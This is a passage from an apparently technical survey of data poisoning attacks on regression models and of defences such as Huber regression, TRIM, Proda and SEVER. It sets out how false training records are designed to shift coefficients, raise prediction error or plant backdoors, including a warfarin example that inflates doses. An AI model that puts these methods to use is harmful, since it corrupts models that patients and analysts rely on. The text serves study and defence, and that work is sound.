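| (10, −10) | −20 | 0.91 | −0.82 | −1.82 |

The record (3, −3) almost erases the effect, leaving a coefficient of 1/19, and (4, −4) reverses its sign, giving −6/26. A residual plot is a poor way to detect such records, as the last column shows. Refitting moves the line towards the false record, which multiplies that record's residual by $1-h$. The record (10, −10) does by far the most damage, yet it ends up as close to the new line as the almost harmless record (1, −1).

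For a fixed residual, the pull in this example peaks at $x_0\approx3.2$, where the leverage is one half. Further out, the leverage keeps rising but the pull weakens, because a small change in slope is enough to bring the line close to the record.

### The best record for a given budget

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, work out which single record changes a chosen coefficient most when the Euclidean length of $(x_0,y_0)$ can't exceed $\eta$. The change in coefficient $i$ is

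$$\frac{a^\top x_0\,\big(y_0-x_0^\top\beta_0\big)}{1+x_0^\top A\,x_0}$$

where $a$ is the $i$-th column of $A$. Both the numerator and the denominator are quadratic in the record. The numerator curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the problem isn't convex, and a search by small steps could in principle stop at a record that isn't the best.

Li and colleagues avoid the search by rescaling the record so that the denominator equals 1. This leaves a quadratic function to minimize inside a single ellipsoid, a problem with a well-known exact solution even when the function isn't convex. After a change of coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, the best direction is an eigenvector of a matrix with exactly one negative and one positive eigenvalue. The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue gives the record that lowers the coefficient most, and the eigenvector for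 the positive eigenvalue gives the record that raises it most. Negating either record gives another solution, since $(-x_0,-y_0)$ has the same effect as $(x_0,y_0)$.

In the one-feature example, the obvious guess, (3, −3), has a length of 4.24 and lowers the coefficient to 0.0526. The best record of that length, about (3.08, −2.92), lowers it to 0.0520, so the guess was nearly optimal. With the same budget, an attacker can lower the coefficient by 0.95 but raise it by only 0.31, because raising it requires a false response above the value the line already predicts, and the attacker uses much of the budget to reach that value.

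The best possible change also depends on the size of the dataset. For $n$ records with uncorrelated features of unit variance, it depends on the budget only through $\eta^2/n$. With 100 times as many genuine records, the false record's norm has to be 10 times as large to have the same effect.

### Features that move together

Correlated features make a coefficient much easier to change. Suppose a surveyor has data on ten property sales and regresses price on floor area and number of rooms. All three variables are centred on their averages, and the two features are scaled to a variance of 1. The correlation between area and rooms is 0.95, both coefficients are 1, and the noise in the prices has a variance of 1.

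An attacker adds the sale of a large open-plan flat, one standard deviation above average in area and one below in rooms, at a price of −2.5. Its area and room count are each ordinary, but the genuine sales include hardly any large homes with few rooms, so they provide little information about what such a home is worth. The false record has a leverage of 0.8 and changes the coefficients on area and rooms from (1, 1) to (0, 2). If area and rooms were uncorrelated, the same record would move each coefficient by only about 0.2.

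Predictions for the genuine sales barely change because the two coefficients still sum to 2. The total squared error on those sales, typically about 8, rises by only 1. A single record is enough to cause the swap between area and rooms described at the start.

The false record also makes the wrong answer look reliable. On the genuine data, each coefficient has a standard error of about 1, so a careful analyst would conclude that the data can't separate the effects of area and rooms. The false record supplies the missing contrast between the two variables and reduces the standard errors to about 0.5. The analyst would then report a strong effect of rooms and none of area.

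Ridge regression weakens the attack because it adds a constant to the diagonal of $X^\top X$ before inverting it. Li notes that the rest of the analysis stays the same. In this example, adding 1 reduces the open-plan flat's effect on each coefficient from 0.40 to 0.29 times the flat's residual, while shrinking the genuine coefficients only from 1 to 0.95.

### Holding the other coefficients still

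An attacker may want to change one coefficient without disturbing the others, since an analyst might notice if several familiar results changed at once. Li and colleagues minimize

$$\tfrac12\big\lVert\hat\beta_{-i}-\beta_{0,-i}\big\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat\beta_i^2$$

where the subscript $-i$ means every coefficient except the target. A positive $\lambda$ shrinks the target and a negative one enlarges it. The objective is now a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials, and the eigenvector solution no longer applies. They instead solve a sequence of convex problems that approximate the original one more and more closely, a technique known as Lasserre's relaxation. In their tests, the second or third problem in the sequence already gave the exact optimum.

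To change only the $i$-th coefficient, the attacker has to choose features proportional to the $i$-th column of $X^\top X$, because the coefficients move in the direction $Ax_0$. In the housing example, a false sale that changes only the area coefficient must have area and rooms in the ratio 1 to 0.95, like a typical home. The genuine data already determine the price of such a home well, so the false price has to be far from the prediction. If the home's area is one standard deviation above average, it has to sell for 11 units below its predicted price to bring the area coefficient down to zero, while the open-plan flat needed a residual of only 2.5. The total squared error on the genuine sales then rises by 10 instead of 1. With correlated features, lowering one coefficient while raising another therefore takes a smaller residual and is harder to notice than changing one alone.

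### A test on stock-market data

*ISTANBUL STOCK EXCHANGE* (Akbilgic, 2013) contains daily returns for the Istanbul market and seven other indexes on 536 working days between June 2009 and February 2011. Li and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the Istanbul return from the other seven. They attacked the fourth coefficient with a budget of 0.2 and the fifth with a budget of 0.1, and compared each designed record with the best of 10,000 random records of the same length.

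They report that the designed record was much more efficient than the random ones and changed the targeted coefficient dramatically, but they plot the coefficients without giving numerical values. They describe the first attack as shrinking the fourth coefficient, whereas Li's later dissertation describes what appears to be the same test as enlarging it. The test is therefore better evidence that one record can have a large effect than of what that effect was.

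A budget of 0.2 is about five times the length of the vector of eight returns on a typical day, equivalent to all eight markets moving by 7% on one day. Somebody would probably check such a record, though real markets occasionally have days like that. The typical length, roughly 0.04, is based on a student analysis of the same data by Rele, which implies that S&P 500 returns had a standard deviation of about 1.4%.

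The sixth and seventh coefficients also changed substantially, although the attacker wasn't targeting them. If Li and colleagues kept the dataset's column order, these belong to the European and emerging-market indexes. Rele reports that the European index has a correlation of 0.94 with the German index and 0.95 with the British index. Together, the German and British indexes explain roughly 95% of the European index's variation, which makes its diagonal entry in $A$ about 20 times as large as it would be for an uncorrelated feature. As a result, a record designed to change another coefficient can easily change the European one too.

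With a budget of 1, the more selective attack brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. A data point that large is comparable to all eight markets moving by 35% in a day, which no analyst would accept as genuine.

The relaxation method also beat projected gradient descent in these tests, but the original comparison averaged gradient descent's results over 100 random starting points, and a real attacker would keep the best result. Li's dissertation also reports the best results, which were similar to the relaxation's for the attack that enlarges the fourth coefficient. Projected gradient descent with many restarts may therefore be enough in practice.

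### Altering the whole feature table

An attacker with access to the stored data can edit genuine records instead of adding one. Li and colleagues study an attacker who replaces $X$ with $X+cd^\top$. The vector $d$ is a pattern of changes to the features, and $c$ scales that pattern for each record. These "rank-one" changes include altering a single entry, rewriting one column and blanking out one record's features. The attacker's budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

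The result depends heavily on the smallest singular value of $X$, which measures how much the records vary along the combination of features that varies least. In the housing data, this combination is the difference between area and rooms, and the smallest singular value is about 0.71. An attacker with a budget of that size can replace each home's area and rooms with the average of the two. This makes the columns identical, so least squares has no unique solution. The average change is only about 0.16 standard deviations per entry.

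As the columns get closer to identical, the coefficients can grow without limit. Suppose the genuine coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5. An attacker who uses 90% of the budget shrinks every difference between area and rooms to a tenth. Reproducing the same prices then takes ten times the weight on that difference, so the coefficients become 6 and −4.

For the stock-market data, the smallest singular value is 0.053. A change of this size, spread over 536 days and seven indexes, typically alters each return by less than 0.1 percentage points. This would be very hard to spot and is far less conspicuous than adding a 7% day, but changing individual entries requires write access to the entire table.

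Li and colleagues present the rank-one attack as a universal bound on the effects of simpler changes. This bound becomes infinite once the budget reaches the smallest singular value, so it is uninformative for added records with budgets of 0.1 or 0.2. The effects of added records are always finite because an added record can't remove variation from the genuine data.

Below the point of collapse, the search for the best rank-one change is again non-convex. Li and colleagues alternate between finding the best $c$ for a fixed $d$ and the best $d$ for a fixed $c$. Each step has an exact solution, so the result never gets worse, but the method may not find the best change overall. The method was faster and more stable than gradient descent, which became erratic near the point of collapse.

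Li also tested the attack on 1,599 red wines, using it to enlarge the coefficient on density in a model that predicts quality. The model fitted the altered training data well but had very large errors on the untouched test wines. Enlarged coefficients should produce such errors, because unaltered wines still vary in the direction where the attacker had nearly removed the variation. A test on clean data would therefore expose the attack, but a test set drawn from the same altered table might not.

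### Whether standard diagnostics would flag the record

The most common measure of a record's influence, Cook's distance, compares the model's predictions with and without a given record. For a record with leverage $h$ and residual $e$ after fitting, it is

$$D=\frac{e^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h}{(1-h)^2}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance. Analysts often investigate records with a distance above 1, or above 4 divided by the number of records. Because the formula takes leverage into account, it can catch records that a residual plot would miss. If the one-feature example has ten genuine records with a noise variance of 1, the false record (3, −3) has a Cook's distance of about 6.

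The open-plan flat has a distance of about 2.4, so an analyst would notice it too. But after refitting, its residual is only half the standard deviation of the noise, and a home with that much space and few rooms could well exist. *Influence Analysis with Panel Data* (2023) warns against simply deleting a flagged record, because it may be valid. If the sale were genuine, it would be the most informative record in the dataset. Only outside evidence, such as a land registry entry, could show whether it is genuine.

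An attacker can also avoid the flag by splitting the false record into smaller ones. Li points out that $K$ copies of the record, each divided by $\sqrt K$, have exactly the same effect on the coefficients as the original. This holds for a model without a constant, because the attacker can't shrink the constant's entry of 1. Nine copies of (1, −1) do the same damage as (3, −3), but each has a Cook's distance of only about 0.04, because deleting one copy changes little while the other eight remain. Statisticians call this masking, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces warnings about its effect on Cook's distance back to at least 1995.

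In the stock-market test, Li split the designed record into 16 copies, which looked like ordinary data on scatter plots. By the estimate above, each copy is about as long as a typical day's record. The copies would make up 3% of the data, and an attacker might plausibly be able to add that many. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but an attacker could vary the copies slightly.

Hiding an effect can also require many false records. In the one-feature example, adding nine copies to ten genuine records gives a poisoning rate of 47%. Erasing a weak effect takes far fewer records. If the genuine coefficient were 0.1 instead of 1, a single record at (1, −1) would reduce it to exactly zero.

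Group methods can help with masking. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) combines one statistic that counters masking with another that counters swamping, the opposite error of flagging genuine records. Correlated features make both errors worse. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (Soale and Lukman, 2025) simulates 100 records, five of them outliers, with ten features each. Cook's distance found four of the five outliers when the features were uncorrelated, but flagged more genuine records when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5.

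Soale and Lukman's own measure gives less weight to distant records when it estimates how the response changes around each point. In both settings, one version found all five outliers with no false alarms. But those outliers came from a distribution shifted by five standard deviations in every feature and were not designed to escape detection. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how the measure would perform against Li's copies.

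## Poisoning training data to increase prediction error

An attacker who wants large errors on future predictions usually adds many false records to the training data, and the best position for each depends on where the others are. No formula gives the best set, so the attacker has to search for it by moving records and refitting the model. An attacker who targets only one coefficient can often calculate the best false record exactly.

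### Tracing the damage through the refit

Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature and response to run from 0 to 1 and then search as follows:

1. Copy some genuine records at random and change their responses.
2. Fit the model to the genuine and false records together, and calculate its MSE on clean records.
3. Take one false record and work out which small change to it would raise that MSE fastest.
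4. Move the record in that direction, without leaving the 0-to-1 range, and refit the model.
5. Do the same for every other false record, and go round again until the MSE changes by less than 0.00001.

For the third step, the attacker again uses the fact that the gradient of the training objective $L$ is zero at the fitted coefficients both before and after the change. If $z$ is the false record's features and response, and $\theta$ the coefficients including the constant, this gives

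$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial z}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta z}L,\qquad \nabla_z\,\mathrm{MSE}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

The inverted matrix describes how sharply the training objective curves around the fitted coefficients. In directions where it curves only slightly, such as the difference between floor area and number of rooms, a small change to one record changes the coefficients a lot.

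This works well for linear models, but the time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a network with millions of them. Training a network also rarely ends at a point where the gradient is exactly zero. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore run a limited number of training steps and trace how the false records influenced them. They believe they are the first to study optimized attacks of this kind on deep networks for regression.

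### What a continuous response adds

Suppose the attacker applies this search to the surveyor's four sales and has to stay within the genuine ranges of 1 to 4 km and £440,000 to £500,000. They add a copy of the sale at 3 km, changing its price from £460,000, a third of the way up the price range, to £480,000, two-thirds of the way up. The refitted model values a house at 3 km at £464,600 instead of £460,000.

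For least squares with one false record of leverage $h$ and response $y_c$, the MSE on the $n$ genuine records changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MSE}}{\partial y_c}=\frac{2}{n}\,(1-h)\,\big(\hat y_{\text{poisoned}}(x_c)-\hat y_{\text{clean}}(x_c)\big)$$

The poisoned model predicts a higher price at 3 km than the clean one did, so the attacker can increase the error by raising the false price further. Moving the false sale away from the centre of the data also increases the error.

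| False sale | MSE on genuine sales | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 3 km, £480,000 | 18 | £4,200 |
| Change only the distance: 4 km, £480,000 | 97 | £9,800 |
| Change the price too: 4 km, £500,000 | 218 | £14,800 |

Earlier attacks on classifiers chose a false label and then adjusted only the features, because there are no values between one label and another. Jagielski and colleagues' main improvement was to adjust the response as well. On a dataset of malicious and harmless PDF files, where the response can only be 0 or 1, their method was about as effective as the older attack.

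A false response has no natural limit, and neither does its effect on a least-squares fit, whereas a false class label can at worst name the wrong class. If the surveyor's database accepted any price, a single false sale at 5 km for £2.92 million would raise the valuation of the house at 4 km by £1 million. Studies therefore restrict false responses to a permitted range, and the width of that range largely determines how much damage a record can do.

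### Damage on three datasets

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on models that predict house prices, the interest rates of loans on the Lending Club platform, and patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third of them for training, and varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20%.

Their attack can start by reflecting a response about the middle of the range (0.3 becomes 0.7) or by moving it to the opposite end (0.3 becomes 1). The search can then change the features alone or the response as well, and it can measure damage on the genuine training records or on a separate validation set. The table gives the MSE of a LASSO model of house prices under five combinations of these settings. The first is the baseline, which they adapted from an attack on classifiers.

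| Starting response | What the search moves | Damage measured on | MSE at 12% | MSE at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | Features | Training records | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Opposite end | Features | Training records | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Reflected | Features and response | Training records | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Opposite end | Features and response | Training records | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Reflected | Features and response | Validation set | 0.369 | 0.369 |

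Prices here range from 0 to 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an MSE of at most 0.25. The poisoned model does worse, with an MSE of 0.369.

Measuring damage on a validation set raised the MSE sevenfold in this case, probably because there were only about 470 training records (a third of 1,400) for 275 features, counting each category as a separate column. A model with so few records per feature can fit the genuine training records fairly well and still fail on new houses, so the training error is a poor guide to the damage. Each false record also has more leverage than it would in a larger dataset.

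The largest increase in any test was 156-fold, measured by the model's MSE. The increase was far smaller for the loan model. With LASSO and 20% poisoning, its MSE was 0.027 under the baseline attack and 0.038 under the best attack. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a linear model already fitted the loan data badly before the attack. As with the ship and murder data in the attacks on neural networks, a large multiple may mean only that the model was very accurate before the attack.

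In the warfarin results, the attack on LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20% changed the predicted dose by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients, by at least 139% for half, and by at least 359% for a tenth. (The paper's introduction calls the first figure an average, but its table lists quantiles.) The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. Unless the model predicts negative doses, any change above 100% must be an increase, so at least half of the patients would have received more than double the dose predicted before the attack. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by about 75% or more.

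### A faster attack with less information

The optimized attack took between five and seven minutes on the housing data. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack that takes about a tenth of a second. It generates records that match the mean and covariance of the genuine data, then rounds each feature to 0 or 1 because the optimized records tended to end up near the corners of the permitted range. The attacker then queries the fitted model for a prediction on each record and sets the response to the opposite end of its range.

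The statistical attack usually did less damage than the optimized attack, but the two were equally damaging for ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data, and the statistical attack beat the optimized one by 11% for LASSO on the loan data. The statistical attack, which doesn't use gradients, can do better only if the optimized attack's gradient search stops before finding the most damaging records.

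An attacker with a good sample of similar data may not need to see the training set. In one test, the attackers designed their records on a substitute dataset and used them against a model trained on another dataset from the same source. For LASSO on house prices, these records produced an MSE 78% higher than records designed on the real training data. For ridge regression on the same houses, they produced less than half the MSE. In the other tests, they did between 89% and 130% of the damage done by records designed on the real data.

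Both attacks can produce false records of things that couldn't exist, because they only require the value in each column to be between 0 and 1. In the housing data, each neighbourhood has its own column, with a 1 for houses in that neighbourhood and a 0 for the rest. Rounding the columns independently can put a house in two neighbourhoods or in none, and a gradient step can leave a fraction such as 0.4 in a neighbourhood column. A simple consistency check would reject these records, and the paper doesn't show how much damage the attacks could do using only records that pass such a check.

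### Flipping the responses of ordinary records

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that the statistical attack barely affects nonlinear models. With 10% false records, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The false records sit in corners of the feature space where genuine records are rare, so a flexible model can fit both groups, while a straight line can only fit one better by fitting the other worse.

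One attack makes the false records contradict the genuine ones. The attacker needs only a similar dataset and a plausible range for the response. From that dataset, the attacker takes the records whose responses are closest to either end of the range and moves each response to the opposite end, leaving the features unchanged. Because the features are genuine, the false records contain no impossible combinations and lie where the model already has data. Even a flexible model can't fit both responses there, and a least-squares fit falls between them.

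Müller and colleagues tested poisoning on 26 datasets and seven types of model, giving the attacker a quarter of each dataset as substitute data. Adding 4% of false records doubled the average MSE of most models, from about 0.003 to 0.006, so typical errors rose from about 5.5% to 7.7% of the response range. Linear and nonlinear models were about equally vulnerable. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which both give large errors less weight than squared error does.

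The table shows the effect of 2% poisoning on warfarin predictions. A dose counts as acceptable if it is within 20% of the correct one.

| Model | Mean error before (mg a week) | Mean error after | Change in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | −21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11% |
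| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | −14% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |

Support vector regression was less robust here than it was on average across the 26 datasets. Huber regression lost almost no accuracy, though its resistance depends on where the false records lie in feature space. The flipped records have ordinary feature values, so they have little leverage.

The width of the permitted range explains why so few records do so much harm. About 85% of the doses in this dataset are in the lowest 15% of the range, and 90% of Jagielski and colleagues' patients were on 52.5 mg a week or less, so the highest dose must be roughly 300 mg. If 2% of the records falsely list that dose, the average rises by about 5 mg. With a cap of 100 mg, the same number of false records would raise it by less than 1.5 mg. One or two real patients on extreme doses can therefore widen the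 range enough for an attacker to do much more harm.

The attack picks the records whose doses are furthest from an end of the range. Because most doses are low, nearly all of these records belong to patients who need very little warfarin, and the attack assigns them the maximum dose. The poisoned model then learns to raise the dose for similar patients, and too much warfarin causes bleeding.

### Backdoors

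A neural network that fits corner records without losing accuracy elsewhere has still learned the wrong responses for those corners, and an attacker who can later submit an input from there can exploit this. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the model predicts a wrong number whenever an input contains the trigger. The model should behave normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

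Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, used falsely priced training records to plant a backdoor in a network that prices financial derivatives. They surrounded these records with correctly priced ones and found that the attack fails without the correct records. A regression network interpolates between its training records, so isolated false prices would presumably distort predictions over a wide area around them, while correct neighbours confine the error to a small region.

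*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tries the same with linear regression. The trigger is a combination of ordinary feature values that some genuine records already have, so the attacker only has to change responses. Simonov builds it by ranking the features by importance and, for each one in turn, keeping only the records with the most common values, discarding at most 13% of the remaining records each time. With 50 or 60 features, this leaves about a tenth of the data. The attacker then raises the responses of some of those records, either to the maximum or partway to it.

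The experiments used data on 1,121 houses and 4,683 warfarin patients, with poisoning rates from 1.2% to 6.4%. At rates above about 2%, the error was higher on records with the trigger than on other records, and predictions for records with the trigger rose to 2.9 to 5.7 times their former level. On the warfarin data, the mean squared error reached 0.3 for records with the trigger and stayed below 0.02 for the rest.

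Simonov concludes that all the attacks succeeded, but the models may not have stayed accurate on ordinary inputs. An MSE of 0.02 means a typical error of 14% of the response range, almost as wide as the band that contains 85% of the warfarin doses. The housing results are worse, with a highest MSE for triggered records of about 0.14, roughly three times the MSE on the other houses. If that ratio holds at the highest poisoning rate, the typical error on an ordinary house was over 20% of the price range. Most prices lie within a band only 15% as wide as that range, so anyone who tested this model on clean houses would reject it.

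The difficulty is probably inherent in linear models. A linear model adds a separate contribution from each feature, so it can't raise a prediction only when all 50 features match the trigger. A house that matches 45 of them also gets much of the increase. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise note that targeted attacks on linear regression affect records outside the target. A neural network is better suited to a backdoor because it can respond to a combination of features without responding to the individual features.

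Backdoors in regression may also be harder to find than in classification. Some defences for classifiers test each label in turn to see whether an unusually small change to the input can force it. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) observes that a regression model has infinitely many possible target values, so a defender can't test them all. The paper also reports that the trigger acts through all the neurons in a network's internal features, which makes it hard to isolate. Its method, DRMGuard, uses a trigger search designed for regression, and it detected various backdoors in image models on four datasets. In derivatives pricing, a defender can also compute the correct price with slow numerical methods, so Li, Kesidis and colleagues search for inputs where the network's error peaks close to many training records.

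Simonov also tested the backdoor in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals keep their data, train the model locally and send only the updated coefficients to a central server. Between one and six of the ten participants were malicious. A defence that penalizes suspiciously similar updates worked except when there was only one attacker, because there were no other malicious updates for the attacker's to resemble.

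### Who could carry out these attacks

The warfarin dataset helps in judging how realistic these attacks are because its origin is known. It combines records from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. One contributor slightly larger than average could therefore carry out the 2% attack described by Müller and colleagues, who suggest motives ranging from personal malice to betting on a company's share price. Jagielski and colleagues' 20% attack would take about a dozen average contributors acting together, and the 8% version about five.

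However, a contributor who supplies 1.7% of this dataset supplies records for about 94 patients. If the records show who supplied them, a centre that reports the maximum dose for every patient would stand out immediately. A similar number of false records would be much harder to notice in data that a company scrapes from the web, because the attacker only has to post them where a crawler will find them. Jagielski and colleagues add that many models retrain regularly on new data, some of it from platforms to which attackers can submit entries, such as the file-sharing site VirusTotal, which collects suspicious files. Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add false records.

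The attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. The optimized attack in its strongest form requires knowledge of the training data and the learning method. The statistical attack requires less, but the attacker has to query a fitted model before training, which is possible only if the owner is retraining an earlier version. The response-flipping attack requires neither the model nor the training set, so it is the most realistic of the three in this respect. But the substitute data in its tests came from the same dataset as the training data, and an outsider may only have data on a different population of patients or houses.

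Most of this research counts overestimates and underestimates alike as error. Attackers who want only one or the other can use the same search if they replace the mean squared error (MSE) with the average prediction, but the published results don't show how many false records they would need. The damage figures also assume that the analyst fits the model without filtering the data. Filters such as Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM remove many of the cruder false records, and newer attacks are designed to evade them.

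The evidence that such attacks already happen is weaker than some papers suggest. Müller and colleagues write that data poisoning has been observed in real life, but the two papers they cite report the researchers' own attacks on classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues list practical demonstrations against spam filters, malware detectors and systems that recognize network attacks, but these are also research studies, and none is about predicting a number. The experiments are good evidence of what a dishonest contributor could do to a regression model, but not of how often anyone tries.

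## Filters and robust estimators against poisoned training data

An analyst who suspects that some training records are false can try to find and delete them, or use an estimator that a few bad records can't move far. In practice the two approaches overlap, because most methods must fit a model before judging which records look wrong, and the false records influence that fit.

### The breakdown point

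The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares, one record is enough. In the surveyor's data, every extra £100,000 on the false sale at 5 km adds £40,000 to the valuation of the house at 4 km, without limit. The breakdown point of least squares falls toward zero as the dataset grows, because one record becomes a smaller share of the data. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because an attacker must supply half of the prices to move the median price arbitrarily far.

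No method can withstand poisoning of more than half the records using the data alone. An attacker who supplies more records than the honest contributors can invent a complete dataset with its own regression line, and there is no way to tell from the data which line is real.

The breakdown point is a crude measure because it assumes that the attacker can enter any value. A database that rejects prices above £1 million limits the damage even to least squares. An estimate can also be badly wrong when the share of poisoned data is well below the breakdown point.

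### Limiting a record's pull, or dropping the record

Huber regression replaces the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large residuals:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\[2pt] k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & \text{if } |r|>k\end{cases}$$

Under squared error, a record's influence on the coefficients is proportional to its residual times its features. Huber regression caps the residual in that product at a threshold $k$. With $k$ set to £5,000, the false sale at 5 km changes the surveyor's slope only from −20 to −17.5, and the valuation at 4 km rises by £5,000 instead of £40,000. The result stays the same if the attacker raises the false price to £2.92 million.

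The features in the product have no cap. Suppose the attacker instead records a sale 20 km from the station for £500,000, a price within the genuine range. Huber regression then gives a slope of +1.3 and values the house at 4 km at about £479,000. The breakdown point of Huber regression is still zero if the attacker can choose the features, because one record with enough leverage can outweigh all the others.

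This explains why Huber regression resisted Müller and colleagues' flipped responses but not Jagielski and colleagues' attack, which also changes the features. On house prices, Huber regression's error under that attack was 3.28 times that of an undefended ridge model. Jagielski and colleagues tuned only the Huber threshold, so weaker protection against overfitting may also have contributed to the error.

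Least trimmed squares ignores the worst-fitting records completely. The analyst chooses a number $h$ of records to keep, and looks for the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}$$

where $r^2_{(1)}\le r^2_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the squared residuals in increasing order. If the surveyor keeps four of the five sales, the genuine four fit a line perfectly, so the method recovers that line wherever the attacker puts the fifth. When the features are well spread out, keeping about half the records gives a breakdown point close to one half. The difficulty is computational, because the number of possible subsets is astronomical for any realistic dataset.

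### TRIM

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, is a fast approximation to least trimmed squares that also allows a ridge or LASSO penalty. The analyst has to supply the number of genuine records, $n$, out of a total of $N$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all $N$ records, and keep the $n$ records with the smallest.
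3. Refit the model to those records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

Each round either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and there are only finitely many subsets, so TRIM always stops. However, it can stop with a false record still in the chosen subset. Suppose the surveyor's random start includes the false sale at 5 km for £520,000 and leaves out the genuine one at 1 km. The fitted line, in thousands of pounds, is 440 + 10 × km. The false sale lies £30,000 from this line and the omitted genuine sale £50,000, so TRIM keeps the same four records and stops. Its MSE on the genuine sales is 1,150, compared with 600 for undefended least squares. Three of the five possible starts end with the false sale still in the subset, so an analyst should run TRIM from many starts and keep the fit with the lowest loss.

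In a large dataset, TRIM's random starting subset contains about the same share of false records as the whole, so the first fit resembles the undefended model. The false records have already distorted this fit, and TRIM can make progress only if they still have larger residuals on it than the genuine records do.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible subset, which TRIM may not find. If $p$ of the records are false, the coefficients $\hat w$ fitted to that subset satisfy

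$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat w)\;\le\;\frac{n}{n-p}\;L(D,w^*)$$

for some set $D'$ of $n-p$ genuine records, where $L(D,w^*)$ is the training loss of the model fitted to the genuine data alone. The argument is short. The $n$ genuine records are one candidate subset, so the best subset can't have a higher total loss. At least $n-p$ of its members are genuine, and their share of that loss can't exceed the total. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the factor is 1.33.

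The bound requires no assumptions about the data, but it covers only the genuine records that the method keeps. Suppose 80 genuine sales are at 1 km and 20 at 4 km, and the attacker adds 20 false sales at 4 km, all for £1 million. The best-fitting subset of 100 includes the false sales, because their prices are identical, and excludes the 20 genuine sales at 4 km, whose prices vary a little. The bound holds for the 80 sales at 1 km, but the valuation at 4 km is wrong by more than half a million pounds. Jagielski and colleagues interpret the theorem as limiting the error on all genuine data, but that interpretation requires every large subset of the data to be representative of the whole.

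Their attack raised the MSE of a ridge model of house prices 60-fold, and TRIM brought it back to within 1% of the clean model's. TRIM did as well for LASSO and on the loan and warfarin data, and it took 0.02 seconds on the housing data. Two other defences failed. RANSAC, which trains models on random subsets and rejects any that fit too few records, left an error 4.66 times that of the clean model. Deleting records that worsened predictions on a small validation sample raised the error to 18% above the undefended model's.

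However, TRIM was given the exact number of false records in these tests, which a real analyst wouldn't know. If 20 of 100 records are false and the analyst allows for 10, TRIM keeps 90 records, at least 10 of which are false. If the analyst allows for too many, TRIM throws away genuine records that fit badly, which may be the only examples of an unusual kind of house. The attack also wasn't designed to get past TRIM.

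### Proda

Proda, from *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), reduces the risk of a bad start by drawing many small groups of records, since a small group is more likely to be entirely genuine. It fits a model to each group, finds the $n$ records closest to that model, refits to those, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest MSE. In the surveyor's data, six of the ten possible pairs contain only genuine sales, and each gives the correct line immediately.

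If a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is false and each group has $g$ records, the chance that a group is entirely genuine is $(1-\varepsilon)^g$. To make the chance of missing every genuine group at most 0.00001, the analyst needs

$$\frac{\ln 0.00001}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^g\big)}$$

groups. A group needs at least one more record than there are features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a model with 5 features therefore needs 38 groups, but one with 88 features needs about 5 billion. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on models with three to eight features.

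The Proda paper recommends assuming a poisoning rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown. On house prices with a true rate of 20%, the MSE after Proda was 0.005 with the correct rate assumed and 0.075 with 10% assumed, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model. But these figures appear to be errors on the records that the filter kept, and any filter can lower that error by deleting records that fit badly. For a bike-rental dataset, the reported MSE falls from 0.015 on clean data to about 0.0000000000000000002 after filtering. An error that small reflects a perfect fit to the surviving records and is not believable for predictions of new ones.

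### SEVER

Filters that look only at residuals have the same weakness as residual plots. In the surveyor's poisoned fit, the false sale at 5 km and the genuine sale at 4 km both lie £40,000 from the line, so their residuals are equally large. SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, designed for regression and classification, also takes the features into account. It scores each record by its gradient, which for linear regression is

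$$g_i = x_i\,(w^\top x_i - y_i)$$

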